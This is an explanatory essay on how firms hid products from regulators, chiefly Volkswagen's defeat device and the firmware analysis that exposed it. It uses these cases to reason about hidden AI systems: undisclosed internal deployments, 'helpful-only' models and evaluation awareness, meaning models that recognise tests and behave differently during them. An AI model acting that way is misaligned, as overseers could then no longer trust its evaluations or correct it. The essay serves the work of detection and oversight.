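# How firms have hidden products and features from regulators, how they were found out, and what this means for hidden AI systems

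## What it means to hide a product from a regulator

Governments appoint regulators to enforce rules for products that can harm people, such as cars, medicines and nuclear plants, but a regulator sees only a small part of what firms do. Some firms have taken advantage of this to hide a product, a site or an accident, and some have built products that behave well during an inspection and differently afterwards. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that cleaned up the exhaust during the official test, and the ride-hailing company Uber used a program called Greyball to avoid officials who were investigating it. The practice is older than either case. *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (Yacobucci, 2015), a briefing for the US Congress, lists cases that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) brought from 1973 onwards, including some against Chrysler, General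 Motors, Honda, Ford and seven makers of truck engines.

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) can run a powerful model inside the company for months before anyone outside hears of it, and a few governments now require them to report on such use. It is still unclear how a regulator might find a model that its developer had hidden, and the older cases of hidden products are the main evidence.

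### How a regulator learns about a product

Most of what a regulator knows comes from the firm itself. The Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement* with Volkswagen sets out a typical example, the American rules for selling a car. A manufacturer needs an EPA certificate for each model year and each group of similar vehicles. To get one, its representative signs an application that contains the results of a published laboratory test and a detailed description of every "auxiliary emission control device", meaning any design element that senses conditions such as temperature, speed or gear and adjusts the emission controls in response. The manufacturer must justify each device, and EPA staff can refuse the certificate if the justification fails, but they cannot assess a device that the application leaves out.

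The laboratory test is meant to make up for this, since it measures the car and not the paperwork. In *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Nash explain that scholars have favoured rules of this kind because the regulator sets the result and the firm chooses how to achieve it, which in theory makes compliance less expensive and does not hold back innovation. These benefits depend on the regulator being able to measure the result. A fair test has to be the same for every maker, and makers have to know it in advance, which gives their engineers a fixed target. In the 1990s, makers of heavy truck engines programmed them to meet the limits at the speeds and torques that the EPA required. During extended driving on the open road, the same engines emitted more than a million excess tons of nitrogen oxides, which help form smog. The EPA sued in 1998, and the makers agreed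 to pay $83 million.

Regulators also check products and sites themselves, though not often. The EPA's laboratory tests only a few dozen vehicles a year, according to Yacobucci, and picks some of them using data from manufacturers. Manufacturers run the main programme of tests on vehicles already on the road. Other industries get closer attention. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) gives the example of American nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site with live access to monitoring data. That arrangement would not help with a plant missing from the regulator's list.

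The remaining source is complaints, which come only from people who notice something wrong. A driver whose car weakens its emission controls may get more power and better mileage, and so has no reason to complain. The people who breathe the exhaust cannot tell which model it came from.

### Existence, behaviour and incidents

A firm can hide that a product or site exists, what a known product does, or what happened in an incident. Nuclear inspection has long treated the first two separately. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022) defines an undeclared facility as one that a state had a duty to report and did not. It has a separate entry for "misuse", with the example of an operator who puts undeclared uranium into a reactor that inspectors already know about, to make plutonium and remove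 it. The agency has a separate objective for detecting each. Inspectors look for misuse by checking a known reactor for signs of unreported production, but to find an undeclared facility they have to consider the state as a whole, with no particular building to start from.

The *defeat device* of US emissions law belongs with misuse, because the regulator knows about the car but is wrong about what it does. A defeat device is, roughly, an undisclosed or unjustified control that weakens a vehicle's emission controls in normal driving while the vehicle passes the official test. However, a control that reduces emission cleaning on the road can be lawful if the official test substantially includes it, if the engine needs it as protection against damage or accident, or if it does no more than starting the engine requires. Engineers have legitimate reasons to write software that changes the exhaust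 treatment according to conditions, so a regulator who finds such software still has to determine its purpose.

Incidents differ from both because they are over by the time anyone investigates. A firm may have declared its product fully and described it accurately, and still hide that it failed, whom it hurt or how long managers had known of the fault. The evidence then consists of records and witnesses, and the firm can reach both before an investigator does. This is why the American offence of obstruction covers destroying or concealing a document to keep it out of an official proceeding. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to obstruction, among other offences.

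### Secrecy, mistakes and disputes over scope

From here on, *concealment* means deliberately keeping from a regulator a fact that it is entitled to know or is trying to find out. Much of what firms keep private does not meet this definition.

A firm can keep trade secrets from competitors without hiding them from its regulator. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) accept that AI developers have good reasons to keep some information private. For example, figures on how a company divides its computing power could reveal its research strategy to competitors, or alert them to a new model well before its release. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers publish summaries and give the sensitive details in confidence to regulators and trusted examiners. This does less for a firm that is worried about the regulator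 itself. They concede that confidential reporting cannot remove the risk that officials will dislike what they read, so such a firm still has a motive to conceal.

Concealment requires intent, so failing to report by mistake does not count. The IAEA's word "undeclared" is broader and covers anything that a state had to declare and did not, whatever the reason. In the criminal case against Volkswagen, the Clean Air Act charge required a false statement or omission that was knowing and material, which roughly means capable of affecting the official decision. The fraud charge also required an intent to defraud. A forgotten form and a suppressed one look the same when they are discovered, but how the firm responds to the regulator's questions usually shows which it was.

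A firm may also argue that a rule does not apply to it. Such arguments are often reasonable, because rules are often vague. Kwon and Casper observe, for example, that new AI laws in California and New York attach duties to models that a developer uses "extensively" inside the company, without defining the word. If a firm makes its argument to the regulator, the regulator has the facts it needs to disagree. A firm that reaches the same view and tells nobody is in a more doubtful position, and if it then gives a false answer to a direct question, that is concealment, however good its legal argument. A firm may also satisfy the letter of a standard at the expense of its purpose, which The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* calls "teaching to the test". This may be bad for the public, but the firm is not hiding anything if it describes its design truthfully.

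Hiding a product from a regulator is different from failing to declare it or disputing whether the rules cover it. A hypothetical laundry must register each of its steam boilers with a safety authority, which tests every registered boiler once a year. The laundry has registered five boilers but runs an unregistered sixth in an outbuilding. If the manager bought the sixth in a hurry and forgot the form, the laundry is at fault but has not concealed anything. If he wrote to the authority that the boiler was too small to fall under the rules, the two sides have a dispute, but the authority knows where to send an inspector. If he locks the outbuilding on the day of the visit, he is hiding the boiler's existence.

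Suppose instead that all six boilers are on the register, but one has a controller that lowers the pressure whenever someone connects the authority's gauge. The laundry is then hiding what a known machine does. If a valve bursts and scalds a worker, and the manager tears the page about it out of the log, the laundry is hiding an incident. It can still lawfully keep its detergent recipe secret, because the authority has no right to the recipe and has not asked for it.

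### Test recognition, and how discoveries unfold

The boiler with the clever controller has *test recognition*, meaning that it can detect an inspection and behaves differently during one. Any such product needs a signal that is present during an inspection and absent otherwise, and a second way of operating. A standard test makes the signal easy to find. Volkswagen's software recognised the driving cycles that regulators had published. People can also do this without software, as when a guard at the gate phones ahead that the inspector has arrived.

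The natural countermeasure is a *paired comparison*, in which an examiner observes the same product once where it can detect the inspection and once where it cannot, and compares the results. US car rules in the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) provide for this by letting the EPA test a vehicle in conditions that drivers would normally meet to investigate a possible defeat device. The manufacturer, which knows the software, must then show that no hidden strategy weakens the emission controls on the road, unless a legal exception applies.

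To make a paired comparison, the examiner needs the product, a setting that the product cannot recognise as a test, and a measure that makes the two results comparable. Even then, a difference does not prove deception, because a car might pollute more on the road due to hills, cold weather or a broken part.

A discovery can be divided into three stages, *anomaly*, *explanation* and *proof*. An anomaly is a sign that something is wrong, an explanation is an account of its cause, and proof is evidence that the firm cannot deny. In the laundry, the anomaly might be a gas bill too large for five boilers. A leak, a faulty meter or a sixth boiler would each explain the bill, and the manager will suggest the leak. Proof comes when an inspector opens the outbuilding and finds the sixth boiler hot. A long time can pass between stages, and the firm can use that time. About eighteen months passed between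 the road measurements that first troubled Volkswagen's engineers and the company's admission. The stages may also need different methods, since a measurement that is good at raising suspicion may be useless as proof.

### What a hidden AI system could be

A *hidden AI system* is a model, or a feature or use of a model, that the developer has not disclosed to an overseer entitled to know about it. It could be a model that the developer trained and never declared, or a declared model with an undisclosed behaviour, such as giving different answers when it detects a cue that an examiner is questioning it.

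A developer could also hide an *internal deployment*, which means its use of a model within the company, without release to customers. The overseer may well know the model's name, because customers use a version of it, but not what the internal version is doing. Kwon and Casper write that the internal version may have fewer safeguards, permission to change the company's own code and the ability to start training runs for other models. Some companies internally use "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, including harmful ones. Charnock and colleagues define internal deployment by the work the model does, so a model counts if it carries out privileged tasks such as AI research, whether or not customers can also use it. Their definition suits an overseer better, because the risk comes from what the model can access.

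Using an AI model internally is ordinary and is not in itself concealment. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before release, according to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), which cites OpenAI's own public account. This was before any of the AI rules that Kwon and Casper examine had taken effect, so OpenAI had no duty to tell a regulator. Today, the same six months of internal use could break the rules in some places, depending on what the developer used the model for and what it reported.

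Somebody had to program the defeat device in a car, but an AI model can develop *evaluation awareness*, the ability to recognise that it is being tested, during training without any engineer writing it. A developer that does not know of such a behaviour cannot be concealing it, but one that has found it and keeps it from an overseer with a right to know is in the same position as the laundry with the clever controller.

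The access a developer grants limits what an examiner can find out. With *black-box access* the examiner can only send inputs and read outputs, much as an engineer can measure a car's exhaust without seeing the software. With *white-box access* the examiner can also inspect the code, the training data or the weights, which are the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds. Neither kind of access shows how the company uses the model from day to day. An overseer who wanted to see that would want an *embedded evaluator*, an outside examiner who works inside the developer with continuing access to its systems and staff. Charnock and colleagues mention a brief arrangement similar to this. David Rein of the evaluation organisation METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring its AI agents and found new weaknesses in it.

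Each of these forms of access needs the developer's consent or a legal order, and this is where the comparison with cars is weakest. A carmaker earns nothing from a car it never sells, so it has to offer its cars to the public, and a university or a rival can then buy one and measure it without asking. A developer can profit from a model that never leaves the company, by using it to write software or help design its successor. Outsiders then can't buy the model or run a paired comparison on it. Kwon and Casper add that the usual signals, such as user reports and independent research, are also missing.

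Legal powers to request information do not always help regulators find a hidden product. A US federal bill that Kwon and Casper discuss would let officials request a developer's code, training data and weights, but officials can only send a request to a company they know the law covers, and they would need the requested information to know that. On their reading, a company could run a highly capable internal system for years in breach of the bill, and only a whistleblower or an eventual release would reveal it.

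## Outside testing: how road measurements exposed Volkswagen

The Volkswagen case is the best-documented example of test recognition, because the company signed an account of what its employees had done. Volkswagen agreed to this statement of facts with the Department of Justice in January 2017, as part of its guilty plea, and promised not to contradict it in any proceeding. The statement is incomplete, since the two sides left out some of what they knew and referred to the supervisors by letters. But it is a strong source for the order of events, because Volkswagen's lawyers had good reason to object to any error about a meeting or date.

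### The decision to cheat

In 2006 Volkswagen's engineers were designing a two-litre diesel engine for the United States, where the company badly wanted to sell diesel cars. American limits on nitrogen oxides were about to become much stricter. Diesel engines use less fuel than petrol engines but emit more of these gases, and removing them is expensive. The Congressional Research Service describes two methods. Selective catalytic reduction adds urea and water to the exhaust, which requires space for a tank and a pump. A nitrogen oxide trap needs regular injections of diesel fuel to clean it, which lowers the car's fuel economy. The project's supervisors concluded that they could not build an engine that met the limits and attracted enough buyers.

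They decided to pass the test with software instead. Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, already had a program that ran an engine in two modes, and Volkswagen's engineers adapted it with help from a Berlin engineering company that Volkswagen half owned. In the official test, a car drives in place on a set of rollers, called a dynamometer, and follows a published schedule of speeds for about half an hour. When Volkswagen's software detected this schedule, the engine ran in a mode that met the limit. Otherwise it ran in a mode that cleaned the exhaust far less, and nitrogen oxides sometimes reached 35 times the limit.

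Some engineers objected. In May 2006 one wrote to colleagues that the Audi function was pure "cycle-beating" and that they absolutely could not use it in that form for the American project. That autumn a group of lower-level engineers, with their supervisors' support, raised the matter with the head of engine development. At a meeting in November he or she heard how the software worked, decided to go ahead and told those present, in effect, not to get caught. The disagreement returned in 2007, and after a contentious meeting on 5 October the next head of the department also approved the project, knowing that the cars could pass emissions tests only with the software.

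Employees raised all of these objections with their superiors. The statement of facts records no employee who took them to a regulator before August 2015. Meanwhile, Volkswagen's staff met officials of the EPA and of the California Air Resources Board (CARB), which issues its own approvals for cars sold in California. The staff described the emission controls in detail but left out the one function on which the certificates depended. The first cars went on sale as 2009 models.

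Around 2012 exhaust parts began to fail in customers' cars, and the engineers suspected that the software was wrongly putting cars in test mode during ordinary driving. Staying in test mode for too long put more stress on the exhaust system than its parts could take. In July 2012 the engineers explained this to two senior supervisors, using a document that showed how the software worked, and both supervisors told them to destroy it.

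To stop the failures, the engineers changed the software so that a car started in road mode instead of test mode and switched to test mode only after recognising a test. This protected the exhaust system, but a car that missed the start of a test might now fail it. The engineers therefore made the software also check the angle of the steering wheel, which a driver has to turn on a road but nobody turns on a dynamometer. Some employees again had doubts and asked their superiors to decide, and a senior supervisor approved the feature in April 2013. Volkswagen put it into new cars and later added it to existing cars during maintenance. Employees told regulators and customers that the update would improve the cars.

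### A study meant to show that diesels could be clean

The measurements that exposed Volkswagen came from a project meant to show European lawmakers that diesel cars could emit less. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre had tested diesel cars on European roads and found that their nitrogen oxide emissions averaged four to seven times the limits. American limits were stricter, and European makers were selling diesels that had passed them, so the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research organisation, wanted to measure those cars on American roads. It invited proposals in November 2012, and engineers at West Virginia University took on the project. According to *WVU Emissions Research and the VW Saga*, a set of slides by Thiruvengadam, one of the engineers, they proposed a budget of $193,662 and received $69,387.

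The researchers had planned to drive in West Virginia and northern Florida. *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance* (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016) recounts that the search for suitable cars took them to southern California instead, and that they then brought CARB's laboratory in El Monte into the project. The study's link to a regulator was therefore partly accidental, and Thiruvengadam says that luck played a major role.

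Thompson, Carder and colleagues reported the results in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014). The team tested three certified diesel cars between March and May 2013. It called them Vehicles A, B and C, which Thiruvengadam's slides identify as a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5. The team rented the Jetta and the BMW, got the Passat from a private owner, and checked all three for fault codes before testing.

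The team installed a portable emissions measurement system in each car to measure the gases leaving the tailpipe during normal driving. WVU Today, the university's news service, describes the system as a scaled-down version of laboratory equipment, about the size of a couple of shoe boxes, that runs on a battery pack or small generator. The team's five routes covered a motorway, a mountain road that climbed about 1,000 metres, and the centres of Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco. The Los Angeles city route was nearly the same as the one from which American regulators originally developed the official test. The team also drove the Passat almost 4,000 kilometres, from Los Angeles to Seattle and back.

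CARB's laboratory then ran the Jetta and the Passat through the official test on its dynamometer. The limit for nitrogen oxides was 0.044 grams per kilometre.

| Car | Exhaust treatment | On the road | Official test in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | Nitrogen oxide trap | 15 to 35 times the limit | 0.022 g/km, half the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | Urea | 5 to 20 times the limit | 0.016 g/km, just over a third of the limit |
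| BMW X5 | Urea | At or below the limit, except about 10 times on the mountain route | Not part of the laboratory tests |

In its admission, Volkswagen gave a higher figure for the same study, up to about 40 times the limit. The difference seems to come from averaging. The Jetta emitted 1.72 grams per kilometre, 39 times the limit, on one drive in San Diego, while the range of 15 to 35 times comes from averages over repeated drives on each route.

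The study was a paired comparison, like the one Portland officials used against Uber. Its design excluded most of the innocent explanations, which made it more convincing than a single bad reading. The team had compared the portable instruments with the laboratory's equipment on the Passat, so a faulty instrument was unlikely. The road drives began with warm engines, which normally emit less than the cold engine at the start of the official test. The BMW met the limit on four of the five routes, so the routes did not make compliance impossible. The Volkswagens were about 10 per cent heavier on the road than in the laboratory, which could hardly explain a 15-fold increase in emissions.

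The results left room for doubt about the cause. The Passat averaged six times the limit on its long trip, but it met the limit on flat stretches of motorway with the cruise control set at about 120 kilometres an hour. The Jetta emitted between 19 and 97 per cent more on drives when its soot filter was cleaning itself. Thompson and colleagues suggested that this process interfered with the nitrogen oxide trap, which could explain a doubling of emissions but not most of the excess. They cited an article about the engine by Volkswagen's own engineers, two of whom were later indicted. The team could not see the software, so it had to rely partly on the maker's account of how the engine worked.

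Thompson and colleagues found the anomaly but did not explain it or accuse anyone. They wrote that their conclusions applied only to the three cars they had tested. Thiruvengadam later stressed that the team "did not find any defeat devices" and that data from three vehicles could not have identified one.

### Fifteen months of false explanations

The team showed its data at a conference on 30 March 2014 and delivered the final report to the ICCT on 15 May. The team had not named the makers, but some Volkswagen employees had learned of the results by then and understood what they meant. Engineers formed a task force to draft answers for the regulators. On 28 April its members gave a supervisor a presentation that included the fines per car Volkswagen might face if the regulators discovered the software. Oliver Schmidt, who ran the company's environmental office in Michigan, wrote to a colleague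 that they should first decide whether to be honest. The next line of the email, which Thiruvengadam reproduces, was "If we are not honest, everything stays as it is." The supervisors chose to hide the software while appearing to cooperate.

CARB investigated the anomaly in coordination with the EPA. Its staff ran their own tests on cars and asked Volkswagen increasingly specific questions. On 1 October 2014, Volkswagen employees told CARB that driving patterns and technical problems explained the difference between road and laboratory emissions. These explanations were believable because traffic, hills and temperature do affect a car's emissions, as the university's own data showed. In December, Volkswagen announced a voluntary recall to correct what it described as a software problem.

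CARB tested recalled cars in the spring of 2015 and found that, even after the repairs, they still emitted nitrogen oxides well above the limit on the road. Each of Volkswagen's false explanations had implied that the excess would disappear once the company fixed the supposed fault. By the summer Volkswagen had few such explanations left.

The regulators, unlike the university team, could also withhold the certificates Volkswagen needed to sell its 2016 diesels, and they threatened to do so. Until then, delay had done the company little harm because it could keep selling the 2015 models while the discussions continued. Supervisors in Germany asked for a briefing and received it on 27 July.

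Even then, two employees who met a CARB official in Traverse City, Michigan, on 5 August did not mention the software. On 18 August supervisors approved a script for the next day's meeting at El Monte. It called for continued concealment so that the 2016 cars would be approved. One employee ignored the script and became the first at Volkswagen to tell American regulators that some of the cars treated their exhaust differently on the dynamometer and on the road. On 3 September a supervisor formally admitted the defeat device to CARB and the EPA, but pretended he had not known of it earlier. The EPA announced the violation on 18 September. In October Volkswagen withdrew its application for the 2016 two-litre models, as The Drive's *Drive Wire* (2015) reported from a congressional hearing.

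Road measurements revealed the discrepancy, the certificates gave the regulators leverage, and an employee explained the cause. The employee was meeting with the regulators because CARB had kept asking about the discrepancy, which Volkswagen could not eliminate, and because the company needed its certificates. The regulators might have found the software without the employee, since other researchers later did so by reading the cars' firmware, but they had not found it in fifteen months of questions and tests. The statement of facts gives no reason for the employee's decision, so it is hard to say how often regulators could count on someone to do the same. Volkswagen's earlier objectors had worked on the same software for years, and none had gone to a regulator.

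Annual certificates gave regulators leverage because Volkswagen could not sell its new cars without them. Regulators could withhold approval until the company gave a satisfactory explanation, and they did not first have to identify the software, show intent or win a case in court. A fine would have required all of that, or a settlement.

### The larger engines, approved on a false assurance

The same leverage failed with Audi's three-litre diesel engine, which Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche put into larger and more expensive cars. These cars cleaned their exhaust with AdBlue, a solution of urea and water. Audi's engineers wrote software that injected less AdBlue during normal driving than during the test. Using less of it allowed the cars to have a smaller AdBlue tank, and therefore a larger boot, and to travel further between services.

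On 27 January 2015 CARB told Volkswagen that it would not approve the 2016 three-litre models until Audi confirmed that they did not have the problem found in the two-litre cars. On 24 March Audi employees said in a presentation that the three-litre models did not have it. CARB approved the models the next day.

CARB had withheld certificates from both engines, so that threat alone does not explain why Volkswagen admitted cheating on the two-litre cars but not on the three-litre ones. For the two-litre cars, officials had measurements that contradicted what Volkswagen told them, and they could test each new answer against them. For the three-litre cars, they asked for an assurance and accepted it. A firm that is already hiding something will give a false assurance to keep its sales, and it has little to fear from doing so unless the regulator can check. Audi's employees gave theirs even though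 they knew that CARB was already investigating the two-litre cars.

Regulators found the second defeat device, in Volkswagen's three-litre cars, within 38 days of announcing that they would test for such devices. By then they knew that a carmaker might have programmed its cars to recognise the official test. They told all manufacturers about the new tests on 25 September 2015, a week after the public notice on the smaller engines. On 2 November the EPA issued a second notice, which alleged that 2014 to 2016 models with the three-litre engine emitted up to nine times the limit. CARB (2015) wrote to Volkswagen the same day that it was "very disappointed", because the company had known since September that the tests were coming.

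CARB's letter also shows how the duty to declare helps a regulator. CARB noted that Volkswagen's applications had neither described nor justified a defeat device in these cars. A car with one would therefore have no valid certificate, and selling it would be a violation. A list of declared controls lets a regulator start by showing that something is missing from it, instead of arguing over what each part of the software is for.

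Volkswagen publicly denied the allegation on the day of the notice. On 19 November its representatives admitted that the three-litre engines contained at least three undisclosed controls, and conceded under questioning that one of them was a defeat device. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the company also said that the device had been in all its American three-litre diesels since 2009, five model years earlier than the EPA had alleged. Audi admitted in May 2016 that two of the undisclosed controls had further elements, and in July it conceded that parts of these were defeat devices too. Volkswagen had publicly apologised and was under investigation in several countries, yet the company still disclosed the details in stages over eight months.

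### The deleted documents

Some Volkswagen staff destroyed evidence in the roughly two weeks between the disclosure of 19 August 2015 and the formal admission of 3 September. The company's American lawyers were preparing a litigation hold, an order to keep documents that may be relevant to a legal case. A lawyer at the German headquarters told engineers that the hold was imminent and that they should check their documents. Several took this as advice to delete files before the order arrived. About 40 employees of Volkswagen and Audi deleted thousands of documents, and at least two asked people at the Berlin engineering company to do the same. On the day of the formal admission, a senior supervisor obtained a hard drive containing supervisors' emails from a colleague's office, and later asked an assistant to throw it away.

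The deletions came too late to save the company, because the regulators already had the measurements and were about to receive the admission. Volkswagen's own investigation also recovered many of the files, and the company reported the destruction to the prosecutors. Investigators could tell from the measurements that the cars behaved differently on the road, but they needed emails, presentations and hundreds of interviews to learn who had approved the software, who had objected and when the supervisors knew. If employees had deleted the same files in 2012, when no regulator was asking questions and nobody was under orders to keep them, there might have been much less to recover. In July of that year, two supervisors tried to get rid of such evidence by telling engineers to destroy their explanatory document.

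### Other products that recognised their tests

Carder and colleagues note that the EPA had sued Volkswagen before, over defeat devices in four of its 1973 models, and that the company settled for $120,000. The truck engines in the EPA's 1998 cases had also passed the official test and polluted more on the road. In the late 1990s the West Virginia centre took a contract to test heavy-duty engines in use and, according to WVU Today, built the first mobile on-board system for measuring diesel emissions. The method the team used on the Jetta therefore came from truck testing.

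After catching truck-engine makers exploiting a fixed laboratory test, American regulators required on-road measurement for truck engines but still relied on the laboratory for cars. In a 2016 list of possible reforms, Carder and colleagues proposed road measurements for cars "similar to" the existing requirements for heavy-duty diesels.

In 2010 the Australian consumer group Choice found that two refrigerator models made by LG, the South Korean electronics company, also contained a device that detected conditions like those in a test laboratory and switched on an energy-saving mode. In a kitchen the refrigerators used more electricity than their labels suggested. LG agreed to compensate the owners. Like the West Virginia team, Choice had no powers over the manufacturer and needed none, because it could buy the product and measure it.

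After September 2015 the EPA applied its wider testing to every 2015 and 2016 diesel car on the American market. In January 2017 it accused Fiat Chrysler of installing at least eight undisclosed emission controls in about 104,000 Jeep Grand Cherokees and Ram pickup trucks. As with Volkswagen, the first evidence was higher emissions in normal driving conditions. The company denied that it had meant to cheat, and settled the civil claims in 2019 without admitting wrongdoing. Its American subsidiary pleaded guilty to criminal conspiracy in 2022 and agreed to pay about $300 million. The EPA found the undisclosed controls less than a year and a half after it began the wider testing, but the dispute about their purpose lasted another five years.

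### Changes to the tests

The EPA announced on 25 September 2015 that it would begin screening cars for defeat devices. CARB told manufacturers that it would use enhanced procedures to check whether modern diesel cars met their certified emissions limits. The official laboratory schedule remained, but the agencies could now routinely add other schedules and conditions, so manufacturers could no longer know the whole test in advance.

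The civil settlement announced in January 2017 also required Volkswagen to road-test its cars with portable instruments "of the same type used to catch VW's cheating", according to the Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. The company runs these tests itself, so they are useful mainly because a court-approved monitor and the regulators can compare the results with their own.

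Europe made the larger change to its rules. The Congressional Research Service observed in 2016 that European emission standards applied only at production, and that Europe had no programme like the American one for testing cars in use. From September 2017 the European Union required new car models to pass a test on public roads with portable instruments, in addition to the laboratory test, and two years later it extended the requirement to all new cars. At first a car could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road. Traffic and weather make every drive different, so software cannot recognise the road test by a fixed schedule of speeds. But the rules limit conditions such as temperature, altitude and driving style during the test, and a maker could still cheat by reducing the exhaust treatment outside those limits.

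Carder and colleagues suggested that regulators could make tests less predictable by using "surprise" schedules or periodically refreshing the official ones. They also raised the possibility of geofencing, which would use a car's location in checks of its real-world emissions. A regulator can keep a published test for certification and use unannounced tests for enforcement, if the limit for the unannounced tests allows for ordinary variation.

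### Penalties and court cases

Volkswagen pleaded guilty and paid a criminal fine of $2.8 billion, plus $1.5 billion to settle civil claims. It had already agreed to settlements worth $14.7 billion for the two-litre cars and $1 billion for the three-litre cars, which included repairs, payments to owners and environmental projects. Under the American sentencing guidelines, the range for the criminal fine alone was $17 billion to $34 billion. Prosecutors took about 20 per cent off the bottom of that range for the company's cooperation, then subtracted $11 billion for its payments to customers and for pollution.

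Whether these sums deter other firms is uncertain. Thiruvengadam noted in his slides that Volkswagen was still the world's second-largest carmaker after a settlement of $30 billion, and wryly called its conduct "one of the smartest" strategies of risk analysis. The company had sold the cars in America for more than six years before it admitted anything, and in 2006 it had no particular reason to expect a university to test them. Its engineers did calculate possible fines, but the presentation described in the statement of facts dates from April 2014, when the cars were already on the road and the study was public.

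A grand jury indicted six Volkswagen executives and employees in January 2017. Schmidt, whom the FBI had arrested while he was visiting Miami, pleaded guilty and received a seven-year sentence. The other five were believed to be in Germany, which does not normally extradite its citizens to the United States. American prosecutors also charged the former chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, in 2018. He denies wrongdoing, and a German trial against him began in September 2024 but stopped because of his health. In May 2025, just over nineteen years after the engineer's email about cycle-beating, a court in Braunschweig convicted four former managers and engineers of fraud and gave two of them prison sentences.

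In Britain, the High Court ruled in 2020 that the software in Volkswagen's cars was a defeat device under European rules. Volkswagen settled with about 91,000 owners in 2022 for £193 million, without admitting liability. A larger case against other makers went to trial in London in October 2025. The claimants allege that diesel cars from Mercedes-Benz, Ford, Nissan, Renault and the group behind Peugeot and Citroën contained defeat devices. The wider litigation involves some 1.6 million owners. The companies deny cheating and argue that they had legitimate technical reasons for the way their emission controls worked.

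These claims are harder to settle than the case against Volkswagen, because no employee of the five companies has explained the software in a meeting with regulators. The owners can show that many of the cars emit more on the road than in the laboratory, but the law allows some reduction in exhaust cleaning, for example to protect the engine. Engineers called as expert witnesses therefore have to work out from the software what each control does and whether the protection it offers is real.

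## Reading the software: what firmware analysis found

The university team that measured emissions from Volkswagen's diesels could not see the program that made them pollute, although every car contained a copy. The program ran on the engine control unit, a small computer that uses the engine's sensor readings to control how much fuel is injected and how much exhaust is cleaned. A program stored in a device like this is called firmware.

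Felix Domke, a programmer from Lübeck, Germany, wanted to check the press reports of cheating against the code. He and Daniel Lange bought some of Volkswagen's control units on eBay, extracted the software and translated the machine code into a form programmers can read, according to Boing Boing's *Dieselgate* (2015). They presented their findings at a hacker conference that December. Domke then joined six computer scientists from Bochum and San Diego in a larger study. *How They Did It* (Contag, Li and colleagues, 2017) explains how the software recognised a test and describes a search of hundreds of other firmware releases for the same design.

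### Getting a copy and a manual

The German supplier Bosch made the EDC17, the control unit in all the cars involved in the scandal. Bosch also wrote its software, and Contag and colleagues found no evidence that carmakers wrote any of the code. Each carmaker adapted the software to its own models by setting constants. Carmakers could switch functions on or off this way, so an examiner has to read the constants as well as the code.

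The most useful documents were Bosch's function sheets, manuals that describe each part of the program in block diagrams. The one that shows Volkswagen's test recognition is 8,771 pages long. Bosch does not publish these manuals, but they circulate among tuners, enthusiasts who modify engine software to improve performance. Tuners also trade files that match the names in the manuals to locations in the program. The firmware came partly from tuners and partly from a Volkswagen website that supplies official updates to repair shops.

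The team could not be certain that its unofficial copies of the manuals were genuine, so it checked key parts against the code, and they matched. The team did not need Volkswagen's consent or a court order, but it relied on confidential manuals that had somehow reached the tuners.

### How the software recognised a test

A defeat device can safely mistake an ordinary drive for a test, because the car then only runs cleaner than it has to. If it mistakes a test for an ordinary drive, the car may fail. General Motors used a crude defeat device in Cadillacs from 1991 to 1995. Testers kept the air conditioning off, so when it was on, the software assumed no test was under way and ran the engine on a richer fuel mixture, which pushed carbon monoxide emissions over the limit.

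Volkswagen's version was more elaborate. It relied on a signal that Bosch's manual calls the "customer-specific acoustic condition", the customer being Volkswagen. The engine ran in its clean mode while the signal was on. The signal came on when the engine started if air pressure and the coolant, fuel and oil temperatures were within set limits. The temperature limits, −50 to 140°C, excluded almost nothing.

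Once the car had exceeded a set speed, the software tracked the time and the distance travelled and compared them with stored test profiles. Each profile was a band between two curves, which gave the shortest and longest distance that a car taking a particular official test could have covered at each moment. If the car left a band, the software ruled out that test for the rest of the drive. A 2009 version had seven bands, and when the car had left all of them, the signal switched off and the engine changed to its road mode. A driver who covered 20 kilometres of motorway in the first ten minutes would be above every band, while a car on the rollers would stay inside one of them because its driver has to follow the published speeds.

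The function developed over several years. The manuals from 2005 and 2006 show no bands, the first five appear in May 2007, and later versions had seven and then ten. In firmware for the Passat released in December 2014, when CARB was already investigating Volkswagen, three of the ten bands also depended on the steering wheel. Turning it more than 20 degrees from the centre for longer than a second ruled out those bands. This let Volkswagen loosen the bands without mistaking too many ordinary drives for tests, and one of them matched ten official tests.

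The signal also came to affect more of the engine. In 2005 it affected two subsystems, both related to fuel, and by March 2009 it affected ten. One of the ten was exhaust gas recirculation, which feeds exhaust back into the engine. More recirculation means less nitrogen oxide but more soot, which wears out the soot filter. New York's attorney general alleged that Volkswagen's filter would last only 50,000 miles at normal load, rather than the required 120,000. That would have given the company a reason to recirculate less exhaust on the road.

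### Searching hundreds of releases

Contag and colleagues wrote a tool called CurveDiff to look for the same design elsewhere. It uses static analysis, which examines a program without running it. The team could not easily run the firmware outside a control unit, and static analysis also covers code that a trial run might never reach.

The search began with a small routine that reads a value off a stored curve. Many parts of the firmware use this routine for ordinary purposes, so CurveDiff listed every use and kept only the pairs that met three conditions:

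- Both uses had to take the same input, which in Volkswagen's case was time.
- They had to read different curves.
- Their results had to meet in one check of whether another value, the distance, lay between them.

The tool traced each value from instruction to instruction, then extracted the two curves and compared them with the published tests. Published tests list speeds, so the tool added these up to get distances. It counted a match if the test's path stayed between the curves, ignoring the last 10 per cent because some versions changed mode just before the end, when the effect on the result would be small.

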